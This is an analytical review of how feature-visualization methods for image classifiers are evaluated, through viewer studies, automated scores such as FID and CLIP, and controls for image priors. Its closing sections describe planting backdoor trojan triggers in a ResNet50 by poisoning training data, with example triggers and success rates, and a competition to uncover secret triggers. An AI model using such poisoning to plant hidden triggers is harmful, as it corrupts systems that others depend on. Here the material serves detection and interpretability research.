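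Covered photographs are also not quite natural images, so the network might treat them abnormally. The researchers compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering and found some overlap for 97.8 per cent of the images. This makes a drastic change in the network's behaviour unlikely, but the check is loose, since a single shared class may have been enough to count as overlap.

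### MACO on three networks

Both of these studies used the 2017 method on an old network. In September 2023, Fel and colleagues adapted the covering test to find out whether their method, MACO, helps viewers on other networks. They recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174. Participants saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with a mask that fades out unimportant areas, MACO images without the mask, or no images. Everyone answered questions about three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. For each network, they tested the output units for 19 classes, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", so each person completed 57 trials.

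In the pilot, people without images were right 83 per cent of the time. One of the two patches had often covered only background, so the team then moved it to another object or to a different part of the same object. This made it harder to succeed by common sense alone.

They report the results as differences in log-odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and a difference of d in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^d.

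| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against the 2017 method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with mask, against the 2017 method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| ResNet50, against the vision transformer | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| VGG16, against the vision transformer | 0.35 | 1.4 |
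| ResNet50, against VGG16 | 0.13 | 1.1 |

All of these differences are significant except the last (p = 0.056). For example, someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without images has odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives about 3.8, or 79 per cent correct. With the mask, the same person would be right about 75 per cent of the time. The mask therefore did not help, although the difference between the two MACO conditions was not significant.

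Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2017 method and showing no images, and they conclude that the method doesn't help people understand deeper networks. That conclusion is too strong, because their results are also consistent with a small benefit. The other comparisons imply that the 2017 images raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would take the person in the example from 60 to 66 per cent. This is close to the improvement that the 2021 study found on InceptionV1, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

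The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. The team also checked whether MACO's advantage varied between networks. A statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data about as well as one that assumed the same advantage on every network, with scores of 11,482 and 11,481, where lower is better. The team chose the second, simpler model, so the table doesn't show whether MACO helps more on the transformer than on VGG16.

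The team removed 17 participants who scored significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. If everyone had guessed, about 3 per cent would have scored that low, but 9 per cent did. Some had probably misread the question and consistently chosen the wrong copy. Removing them is reasonable, but the rule excludes people based on the same answers the study is meant to measure. The 2021 study avoided this problem by using separate trials with obvious answers. Fel and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 came from each condition.

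The study's largest gap is the lack of natural examples. It is good evidence that MACO is more informative than the 2017 method for these output units, but it can't show whether MACO is more informative than a few photographs. In an earlier test, the 2017 method was less informative than photographs. The team acknowledge that result and describe MACO as a first step towards addressing it.

### Nine networks and 767 units

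In the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to uncovered photographs and the earlier forced-choice test. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine networks. They chose the units at random and had 30 people answer questions about each one. This removes the worry that Borowski's result depended on a few units or a single network.

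The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures collected online. With natural examples, viewers were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse.

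Natural examples were more helpful than synthesized images on every network where the team compared them. The team left out vision transformers because it found no image synthesis method for them that it considered justified.

Synthesized images also tended to be less informative for networks that classified photographs more accurately, whereas natural examples showed no such trend. Units in the more accurate networks may be harder to show in a single picture, or the method may work best on the network its inventors used. To guard against the second possibility, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel stopped the program at a comparable activation for each network and adjusted how strongly it pushed a unit's images to differ from one another. They did not reconsider the rest of the method, so the comparison between networks is less fair to synthesis than the comparison on GoogLeNet alone.

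They also report that accuracy drops sharply when the two queries have less extreme activations. Most ordinary photographs produce activations between the extremes, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that viewers can predict four out of five of a unit's responses to them. The team published all the answers so that others could use them to develop computer substitutes for viewers.

All the synthesized images in the 2020, 2021 and 2023 studies came from the 2017 method or a version of it, and the most recent network design tested, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022. These results don't show that photographs would also beat images from a diffusion model, or that they would be as useful for the networks of 2026.

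### The test in the *VITAL* paper

Görgün and colleagues used this test in their second viewer study in 2025, following the 2021 and MACO protocols. Their method came first or joint first in accuracy for both output and hidden units of ResNet50, but all the scores were so high that the differences are hard to interpret.

For the output units, *VITAL* led MACO by only three answers out of 42, which could easily be chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.24). For the hidden units, if all 126 answers per method are treated as independent, p ≈ 0.06 for *VITAL*'s lead over MACO and p ≈ 0.03 for its lead over the 2017 method, which scored 87.30 per cent. The answers aren't fully independent, since each participant gave several and the study covered only nine hidden units, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values indicate.

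Participants also rated their confidence on a scale up to 3:

| Method | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| *VITAL* | 2.81 | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 2.62 | not available |
| MACO | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| 2017 method | 2.45 | 2.05 |

These confidence ratings can distinguish between methods when viewers get nearly every answer right, as with *VITAL* and DeepInversion on the output units. But viewers can feel more confident simply because an image looks more like a photograph.

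The 2021 protocol also included groups that saw natural examples or a mix of natural and synthesized images. Görgün and colleagues report neither condition. Natural examples would have been easy to add, because *VITAL* already selects 50 strongly activating photo crops for every hidden unit it visualizes.

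## Scoring images by computer

A program can score images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas viewer tests give few answers. In their second study, Görgün and colleagues collected only 42 answers per method for output units. However, each score is meant to measure only one of the qualities that make a neuron image good, and an image can score well without having that quality.

### Agreement from a second network

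The simplest score is class agreement, the share of synthesized images that a classifier assigns to the intended class. If the classifier is the network being visualized, the score mainly shows whether the program raised the intended class's output enough, and fooling images can easily score well. Scoring with a second network gives stronger evidence, because an image that exploits an oddity of one network may fail on another. The score then serves as a proxy for how recognizable the images are to people.

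Fel and colleagues call this score transferability. They used each method to synthesize 500 images, each meant to represent an ImageNet class, and gave them to six other classifiers. When the visualized network was a ResNetV2, the six classifiers assigned the intended class to between 82 and 97 per cent of the MACO images. For the 2017 method, the range was 20 to 64 per cent.

Networks trained on the same photographs can share shortcuts. If several of them recognize leopards by their spots, they will all classify a spotted image with no animal in it as a leopard. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already produced images that fooled three networks at once for many classes. The score also works only for output units, since a hidden unit has no intended class.

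### Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of synthesized images with a set of photographs. A program runs both sets through a network, usually one called Inception v3, and records the numbers that a late layer computes for each image. These numbers are the image's features. For each set, the program calculates the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. Then

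FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower distance is better, and two identical sets have a distance of 0.

FID is used as a proxy for the realism of a set of images as a whole. It compares only the means and covariances of the images' features. For example, suppose a feature has the value −1 in half the images of one set and +1 in the other half, while in a second set it follows a bell curve with the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1). The distance between the two sets is 0, even though values near 0 are the most common in the second set and absent from the first. Small samples also inflate the estimate, because two samples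 from the same source almost never have exactly the same averages.

FID also does not measure whether an image is faithful to the unit. A program that returned random photographs of the right class, without using the unit at all, would get a nearly perfect score.

In 2023, Fel and colleagues used FID in what they describe as the first attempt to systematically evaluate feature visualization methods. They added a plausibility score, which measures how far a single image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The transferability figures below are averages over the six classifiers.

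| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | 2017 method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Optimizing pixels directly | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | 2017 method | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Optimizing pixels directly | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
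| | 2017 method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO did best throughout, but its lead in FID is hard to interpret. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, it leads the 2017 method by about 20 points. The complete method's FID on that model is 230.68 in this comparison but 211.0 in the paper's test of MACO's components, so some difference between the two runs changed the score about as much as switching methods did. The transferability results are more convincing because the gaps are much larger.

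Fel and colleagues excluded methods with a trained generator from the comparison because the generator's prior would inevitably improve those methods' FID. They also warn that their scores could penalize images that expose spurious features.

A method can also improve its FID by activating the unit less strongly. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by comparing methods at the same average activation. They tested this on simulated two-dimensional points, where they could calculate distances between distributions directly. One method kept only the points above an activation threshold, and the other gave gradually more weight to points with higher activation. At an average activation of 7, the threshold method was 0.62 from the original distribution and the gradual method was 0.51, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Researchers who report FID could make their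 comparisons fairer by also matching average activation, or at least by reporting it alongside FID.

### Zero-shot classification by CLIP

CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and a picture and a sentence that fits it get similar lists. CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the particular classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

Görgün and colleagues wrote 80 sentences for each ImageNet class, such as "a photo of a candle". CLIP converts sentences and images into lists of numbers, and they averaged the sentences' lists into one list per class. CLIP's top prediction is the class whose list is most similar to the image's. Like transferability, a score based on this prediction is a proxy for how recognizable the image is, but CLIP learned from captions instead of ImageNet's labels, so it is less likely to share an ImageNet classifier's shortcuts.

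Their main table, from 2025, combines this score with class agreement and FID. The class agreement comes from the visualized network itself. According to the main text, the FID features come from ResNet50, but the numbers match the extended table's column for FID computed with each network's own features.

| Network | Method | Class agreement (%) | FID | CLIP's first choice (%) | CLIP's top five (%) |
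|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2017 method | 21.30 | 422.44 | 6.73 | 18.27 |
| | DeepInversion | 100.00 | 35.76 | 29.90 | 55.20 |
| | MACO | 29.43 | 360.74 | 12.87 | 29.73 |
| | *VITAL* | 99.90 | 58.79 | 66.62 | 92.56 |
| ConvNeXt | 2017 method | 60.07 | 59.60 | 2.77 | 8.30 |
| | MACO | 66.07 | 62.55 | 7.20 | 19.77 |
| | *VITAL* | 99.97 | 3.92 | 63.53 | 90.30 |
| DenseNet121 | 2017 method | 15.53 | 1.63 | 4.87 | 12.17 |
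| | DeepInversion | 100.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 25.47 |
| | MACO | 9.20 | 1.80 | 9.33 | 23.20 |
| | *VITAL* | 99.93 | 0.27 | 58.70 | 86.93 |
| ViT-L-16 | 2017 method | 25.30 | 990.51 | 1.67 | 5.13 |
| | MACO | 44.33 | 946.96 | 3.93 | 10.57 |
| | *VITAL* | 99.80 | 126.29 | 68.17 | 92.80 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2017 method | 17.03 | 1983.09 | 10.30 | 28.10 |
| | MACO | 24.87 | 2318.90 | 17.53 | 37.23 |
| | *VITAL* | 89.60 | 147.33 | 55.97 | 85.47 |

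The percentages fit 3,000 images per method, three for each class, so the team could not improve the result by choosing favourable classes.

Scoring images with CLIP separates *VITAL* from DeepInversion, whereas scoring them with the visualized network does not. On DenseNet121, the network assigns the intended class to almost every image from both methods, while CLIP does so for 59 per cent of the *VITAL* images and 10 per cent of the DeepInversion images. The gap between the two scores is even wider for Plug-In Inversion, the fourth baseline in the extended table, where ConvNeXt assigns the intended class to every image and CLIP to only 2 per cent.

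The FID column favours *VITAL* because the method matches the distribution of activations inside the same network that supplies the features. The extended table also gives FID with ResNet50's features for every network, which is a fairer test on the other four. *VITAL* still has a large lead on ConvNeXt, with 88.63 against 369.64 for MACO. On DenseNet121, DeepInversion leads with the network's own features (0.20 to 0.27), but *VITAL* leads with ResNet50's (79.40 to 93.26).

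FIDs from different feature extractors are on different scales, so MACO's scores of 1.80 on DenseNet121 and 2,318.90 on ViT-L-32 don't show which model's images look more realistic.

Even on real photographs that the visualized network had classified correctly, CLIP's first choice was right only 65 to 71 per cent of the time. On ViT-L-16, the *VITAL* images scored slightly higher than the photographs (68.17 to 64.78 per cent). This doesn't make them better than photographs, because a photograph often shows several objects and CLIP might pick any of them, while a synthesized image concentrates on one class. As in the viewer study, *VITAL*'s reference photographs may also account for part of the score.

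MACO's results differ greatly between the two papers. In the 2023 paper, six other classifiers recognized at least 82 per cent of MACO's ResNetV2 images, while in the 2025 paper, ResNet50 recognized only 29 per cent of the images made for ResNet50 itself. The gap may be due to the papers' different networks and image sizes, or to a re-run baseline performing worse than the original. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

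Görgün and colleagues also scored images of 90 hidden units in ResNet50. One measure, called AUC, is the chance that a synthesized image activates the unit more than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most. It was 0.56 for *VITAL*, 0.31 for the 2017 method and 0.26 for MACO. AUC measures activation, which is a poor guide to quality. The 2017 method and MACO were designed to raise activation, so their low values also suggest that neither worked well in this setup.

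### CLIP-IQA and the comparison in *DEXTER*

CLIP-IQA measures photographic quality. CLIP compares the image with two prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and produces a similarity number, or logit, for each. If the logits are a for the good photo and b for the bad one, the score is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Logits of 25 and 24 give a score of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so 15 and 14 also give 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

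*DEXTER* (October 2025) introduces a class-specific version called Semantic CLIP-IQA, which uses the prompts "Good photo of a [CLASS]" and "Bad photo of a [CLASS]". Carnemolla and colleagues intend it to measure both whether the image shows the right class and whether it is a good photograph. But both prompts contain the class name, so much of the name's effect on the score probably cancels out. For example, if the class is "lion", a sharp photograph of a tiger with logits of 23 for the good prompt and 20 for the bad one would score 0.95. A blurred but unmistakable lion with logits of 27 for both would score only 0.50. A prompt that names a different class would be a better test of whether the image shows a lion.

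The paper compares five activation-maximization methods:

| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues (2015) | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.33 ± 0.23 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| DGN-AM (2016) | 0.74 ± 0.21 | 0.57 ± 0.30 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| *DEXTER* | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |

The main text gives DiffExplainer's semantic score as 0.89 instead of 0.90, which doesn't affect the ranking.

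The two diffusion-based methods rank first, which would be expected regardless of what their images reveal about the classifier. *DEXTER* can change only the words of the prompt, and Stable Diffusion was trained to make pictures that look like good photographs. If the search settled on the wrong words, Stable Diffusion would probably still produce a sharp, well-lit picture of the wrong thing, and CLIP-IQA would give it a high score. The version of Stable Diffusion that *DEXTER* uses also encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the model that generates the images is related to the one that scores them.

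The table doesn't include scores for images that Stable Diffusion draws from the class name alone, which would be a useful control. Carnemolla and colleagues ran a similar control for class agreement. They generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. For the 15 classes where the classifier relied on features of the object itself, it assigned 86 out of 100 images to the intended class when the prompt was the class name alone, and 88 when the prompt was optimized by *DEXTER*. For the other 15, where the classifier relied on spurious features, the counts were 43 with the class name and 63 with the optimized prompts.

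Most of the agreement for ordinary classes therefore needed no information from the classifier. The gain of 20 images on the spurious classes is better evidence that the search found something about the network, although results varied widely between classes. CLIP-IQA can't detect this difference because it doesn't use the classifier.

### Disagreement with human judgement

Researchers have compared such scores with people's judgements more thoroughly in work on image generators than in work on neuron images. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues compared 17 scores on many types of generator in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). People judged the pictures from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID and other common scores did not reflect this. Stein and colleagues traced the problem to the networks that supply the features, since what a network encodes depends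 strongly on how it was trained. They found that DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, allowed a much richer evaluation.

They studied image generators, not neuron images, but their finding matters here because Fel and colleagues took their FID features from Inception v3 and Görgün and colleagues took theirs from classifiers. Neuron images made with a diffusion model could therefore get a worse FID than their appearance justifies. The generator could also give them a better CLIP-IQA score, regardless of their content.

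Some scores for neuron images also conflict with researchers' own impressions. Görgün and colleagues found larger MACO images easier to read, but these images scored worse. On ResNet50, when the width rose from 224 to 1,024 pixels, class agreement fell from 29.43 to 2.10 per cent, CLIP's first-choice accuracy fell from 12.87 to 1.60 per cent, and FID rose from 360.74 to 494.57.

*DEXTER* reports that the hand-written prior of Mahendran and Vedaldi scored higher than DGN-AM on photographic quality, 0.82 to 0.74, as measured by CLIP-IQA. The DGN-AM team had compared the two methods by eye and ranked DGN-AM higher. They may have been wrong, since they were judging their own work, but CLIP-IQA may be wrong too. Neutral viewers could settle the question by rating the same images.

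### A program that takes the viewer's test

A program can replace the human viewer in measuring how informative images are. In the forced-choice test, the program compares the two queries with the reference images and picks the query more similar to the strongly activating references. Researchers can then check its choices against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2023.

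Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built an early program for scoring images. It measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how the layers of a trained network respond to two images. For each of the two query images, the program found the most similar of the nine strongly activating reference images, then chose the query with the closer match.

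Klindt and colleagues measured how well their LPIPS-based program agreed with people, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score reached 0.71 in early layers of ResNet50 but was lower in later layers. LPIPS mainly captures visual structure, so it may miss that a bicycle wheel and a steering wheel are both wheels. For this reason, the researchers restricted most of their later analysis to an early layer.

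They also proposed a measure that requires less computation, the interpretability index, which is the average similarity between the five photographs that activate a unit most. A high value means that the photographs look alike, which makes it easier to say what the unit responds to. But the index can't show whether the unit responds to an object or to a background that all five share, and it excludes everything that activates the unit less strongly.

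Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Their machine interpretability score also uses the weakly activating references. For each query q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to strongly activating references − average similarity to weakly activating references

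It then turns the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))))

Here q⁺ is the query that really activates the unit more, and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

The paper gives α as 0.16. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never raise p above about 0.65. The reported scores reach 0.99, so the program presumably divides by 0.16 instead. Suppose the strongly activating query has similarities of 0.45 and 0.30 to the two groups of references, and the other query has 0.30 and 0.35. The values of Δ are then 0.15 and −0.05. Dividing their difference, 0.20, by 0.16 gives 1.25, so p is 1/(1 + e^(−1.25)), or 0.78.

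### How well the machine score matches people

The team compared the machine score with human accuracy on the nine networks from the 2023 study. The earlier researchers had tested two of these networks in several settings, which gave 14 conditions in total. The correlation was 0.98 between the averages for each condition and 0.80 across individual units. Because each human score comes from only about 30 answers, the team estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across units. The team fitted just one number, α, using 5 per cent of the units, which leaves little room for overfitting.

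The score also correctly predicted how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. For both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the team selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged about 0.6. They gave the forced-choice test to 236 people online. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation between the score and people's performance was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

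The researchers checked this score against people's performance on a task, so there is much better evidence for it than for any of the realism scores. It still has the limits of that task, because a program, like a viewer, can choose correctly for the wrong reason by matching grass with grass.

The main results also use natural examples as references. The team applies the score to synthesized images in an appendix and notes that other kinds of explanation may need different settings. DreamSim may also compare two photographs more reliably than a photograph and a synthesized image. Researchers who want to compare synthesis methods with the score should therefore first check it against the responses of viewers who saw images from those methods.

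### What scoring every unit changes

The 2023 viewer study cost at least 12,000 dollars for 767 units, or about 16 dollars per unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Paying viewers to score that many units at the same rate would have cost over a billion dollars.

When a program can score every unit, authors can publish the whole distribution of scores and select figure examples by rank, instead of drawing conclusions from a few units they chose. Klindt and colleagues did this for natural examples, printing five units from different points of the distribution "to avoid cherry picking". An author with 1,000 synthesized images could print those ranked 50th, 250th, 500th, 750th and 950th, so that readers see typical and bad images as well as good ones.

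The score may still be wrong about particular units. Its correlation with human accuracy is 0.80, so it accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation between units. Some units will rank near the top partly because of error, and viewers would probably do slightly worse on them than the score predicts. Researchers also still have to choose settings and random starts, and they could now tune these to the score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel want researchers to build more interpretable networks by optimizing for the score. Researchers who do this will need new viewer tests, because a network could learn to score well under DreamSim without becoming easier for people to understand.

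Different scores can also support different conclusions. Across the 835 networks, units tended to be less interpretable in networks that classified photographs more accurately. By contrast, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that less accurate convolutional networks usually have less interpretable units. It uses other measures, such as how clear and how similar a unit's example images are, and also checks them in user studies. Both findings may be correct because the two studies covered different networks, but a reader can't treat either score as a general measure of interpretability.

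### Automated explanations in the 2026 autoencoder study

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, from September 2026, tests another substitute for the viewer. It judges natural examples, not synthesized images, and the units are features of sparse autoencoders. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a vision model's responses to small patches of photographs.
2. Divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every patch.
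3. Give a language model the captions and activations from five photographs that activate the feature strongly, and ask what they have in common.
4. Give a language model that explanation and the captions of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation for each patch.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

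The result is the autointerpretability score. When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model was using the captions.

They also compared the model's scores with those of 16 people. On 14 photographs, the correlation was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The relationship could therefore be anything from weak to very strong, and the photographs covered only two features. The language model predicted activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

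The researchers then compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Every autoencoder reproduced its vision model's responses well, accounting for at least 89 per cent of their variation, but the autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These scores did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, including the monosemanticity score, which is also meant to measure whether a feature stands for a single concept. Most of the standard measures did not correlate strongly with one another either.

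This doesn't show which measure is wrong. A low autointerpretability score may mean that the feature is hard to interpret, the captions missed the relevant detail, or the language model explained it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* makes the same objection to scoring through written explanations and proposes methods that don't need them. The problem would probably be worse for synthesized images, because the captioning model would have to describe pictures unlike the photographs people usually caption.

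## Checking whether a realistic image shows the neuron or the image prior

A strong image prior can produce a beautiful image regardless of what the unit has learned, and that image may get high ratings from viewers and high computer scores. To find out how much the unit contributed, researchers can visualize units whose training they controlled, or check whether the network processes a synthesized image the way it processes photographs.

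### Networks trained on altered photographs

For the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's design to distinguish 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of them. For one network, the team cut each photograph into quarters and joined them in a random order. For another, they reordered the colour channels so that pure red became green, green became blue and blue became red. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

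They then visualized both groups of output units with the same generator, trained only on ordinary photographs. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often had coherent structure, realistic colours and sharp textures. If the generator alone determined how the images look, the unit for cut-up candles would have given the same kind of image as the unit for ordinary candles.

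These differences show that DGN-AM's realism does not come entirely from the generator. Both groups of units belonged to the same network, so the differences must come from what the units had learned. The blurred classes are the weakest evidence of the three cases, because a failed search for a good image might also blur the details. A failed search is much less likely to produce neatly rearranged quarters.

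The control does not rule out smaller additions by the generator, such as a lawn added to every lawn mower. The lawn would appear in both groups, intact in one and cut up in the other, so the comparison would still look like a success. To detect it, researchers would have to train a network on mowers photographed without grass and check whether the synthesized images still contain a lawn.

Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye. They showed examples from both groups but did not count how many images reflected the alteration. They could easily have run a blind test in which viewers sorted unlabelled images into "ordinary" and "altered". A viewer who guessed would sort 60 or more out of 100 images correctly less than 3 per cent of the time.

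### Classes split by pose

The second control tested why some images lack a whole object, such as the dog units' patches of fur. Either the generator could not draw a whole dog for these units, or the units did not respond to one standard view of a dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with this problem, including school bus and Irish terrier, and moved each class's photographs with a standard, or canonical, view into a new class. They then trained a network on ImageNet with the resulting 1,005 classes.

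The units for the canonical classes now produced whole objects: a school bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet, and a tabby standing and facing the viewer. The units for the remaining photographs produced images like the earlier ones. The generator had not changed, so this rules out the explanation that the generator cannot draw these objects whole. It supports the team's view that a unit trained on varied photographs produces an image without a standard view.

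The split also meant that the network had to become sensitive to pose in order to separate standing terriers from all other terriers. The experiment therefore shows that DGN-AM can display a pose when the pose matters to the unit, but it doesn't show how much pose matters to an ordinary terrier unit.

The canonical classes were also very small before the team enlarged them with altered copies. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs, about 26, had a canonical view, so the team needed about 50 variants of each to reach the usual class size of about 1,300. A unit trained on so few distinct photographs may respond to details of those particular buses. The team again gave visual evidence, printing nine random training photographs and nine synthesized images for each class, and readers have to decide whether they match.

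### A search for copied photographs

A generator could also produce realistic images by reproducing photographs from its training set. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of synthesized images and looked for the most similar training photograph of the same class. They measured similarity separately in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. The layer comparisons help because shifting a copied photograph by a few pixels can greatly change the pixel comparison, while the later layers respond more to content than to exact position.

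They found no evidence of copying, so the sampled images are unlikely to be near-duplicates of photographs in their own class. An image could still combine parts of several photographs. Even if an image is original, the unit may not be responsible for everything in it.

The team considered searching within a class a much harder test than searching the whole dataset. Two lipsticks do look more alike than a lipstick and an unrelated picture with similar colours, but the smaller search can't find a copy that belongs to another class. The team also set no threshold for how close a match had to be to count as a copy, so they judged this result by eye too.

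### Planting a known feature

The altered classes in the DGN-AM experiments differed from ordinary classes in obvious ways, and the researchers knew what to look for. A more demanding test is to plant a specific feature in a network and ask people who don't know the answer to identify it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, faults that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by continuing its training on ImageNet with some images changed or relabelled:

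| Type of trigger | Example | Share of training images affected | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into a photograph | a smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92 to 98% |
| Style of the whole photograph | the texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82 to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | a fork makes it answer "cicada" | about 1 in 1,500 | 31 to 43% |

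Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph. Each of the others worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets, but not other objects, as orangutans.

The team compared nine ways of synthesizing or assembling images. For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and a program, rather than a person, selected the ten that best achieved that method's objective. The team surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Viewers chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

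With the best method, viewers chose the correct trigger 49 per cent of the time. If those who didn't recognize the trigger guessed evenly among the options, about 42 per cent did recognize it. The 2017 method, with its usual Fourier parameterization, gave no convincing sign of success. Images of the target class's output unit worked better when a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. No method helped people recognize the style triggers. The group that saw all the images did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

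Casper and colleagues also synthesized an image for each of the ten hidden neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the target class. These images were less helpful than images of the output unit. The team suggests that the network may recognize a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, or that the ten images may mostly show features unrelated to the trigger.

Some methods with strong priors did well in this benchmark. Two that use a trained image generator and one that selects patches from real photographs were among the best, while the 2017 method, which has a weaker prior, was among the worst. But the three successful methods also optimize for something different. They search for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into other photographs, whereas the 2017 method maximizes a unit's activation. The results therefore can't show which kind of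 prior is more faithful.

An image can also score low and still be faithful. The "cicada" unit still responds to cicadas, and a fork produced the wrong answer in only 31 per cent of cases, so an image of a cicada may accurately show what activates the unit most without revealing the planted fault. A high score is more informative, because an image prior alone would be unlikely to put a fork in a picture of a cicada. Casper and colleagues warn that the network learns planted faults unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also note that a test with 12 triggers and multiple-choice questions is only one way to measure a method's usefulness.

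### Guessing four secret triggers

The same network contained four more trojans that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find them and to beat the 49 per cent record on the other 12. An entry called RFLA-Gen2, which fine-tunes an image generator to produce patches, set the new record, but style triggers remained hard to identify.

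For the secret triggers, contestants gave their own answers instead of choosing from a list and could use any method. The four triggers, with the class each made the network predict, were a spoon (lawn mower), a carrot (drum), a chair (coho salmon) and a potted plant (punching bag).

| Entry | How it represents a trigger | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | patches from real photographs | 1 of 4 |
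| Prototype Generation | pixels adjusted directly, with a weak prior | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | a synthesized patch that a diffusion model redraws | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | a ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | patches from a fine-tuned generator | 4 of 4 |

Prototype Generation and FEUD are the most relevant to the question of priors. Prototype Generation uses a deliberately weak prior to avoid details that look sensible but do not come from the network. FEUD produced the most realistic images in the contest, according to Casper and colleagues. Both methods found three of the four triggers, so realism did not clearly help or harm the search in this small test.

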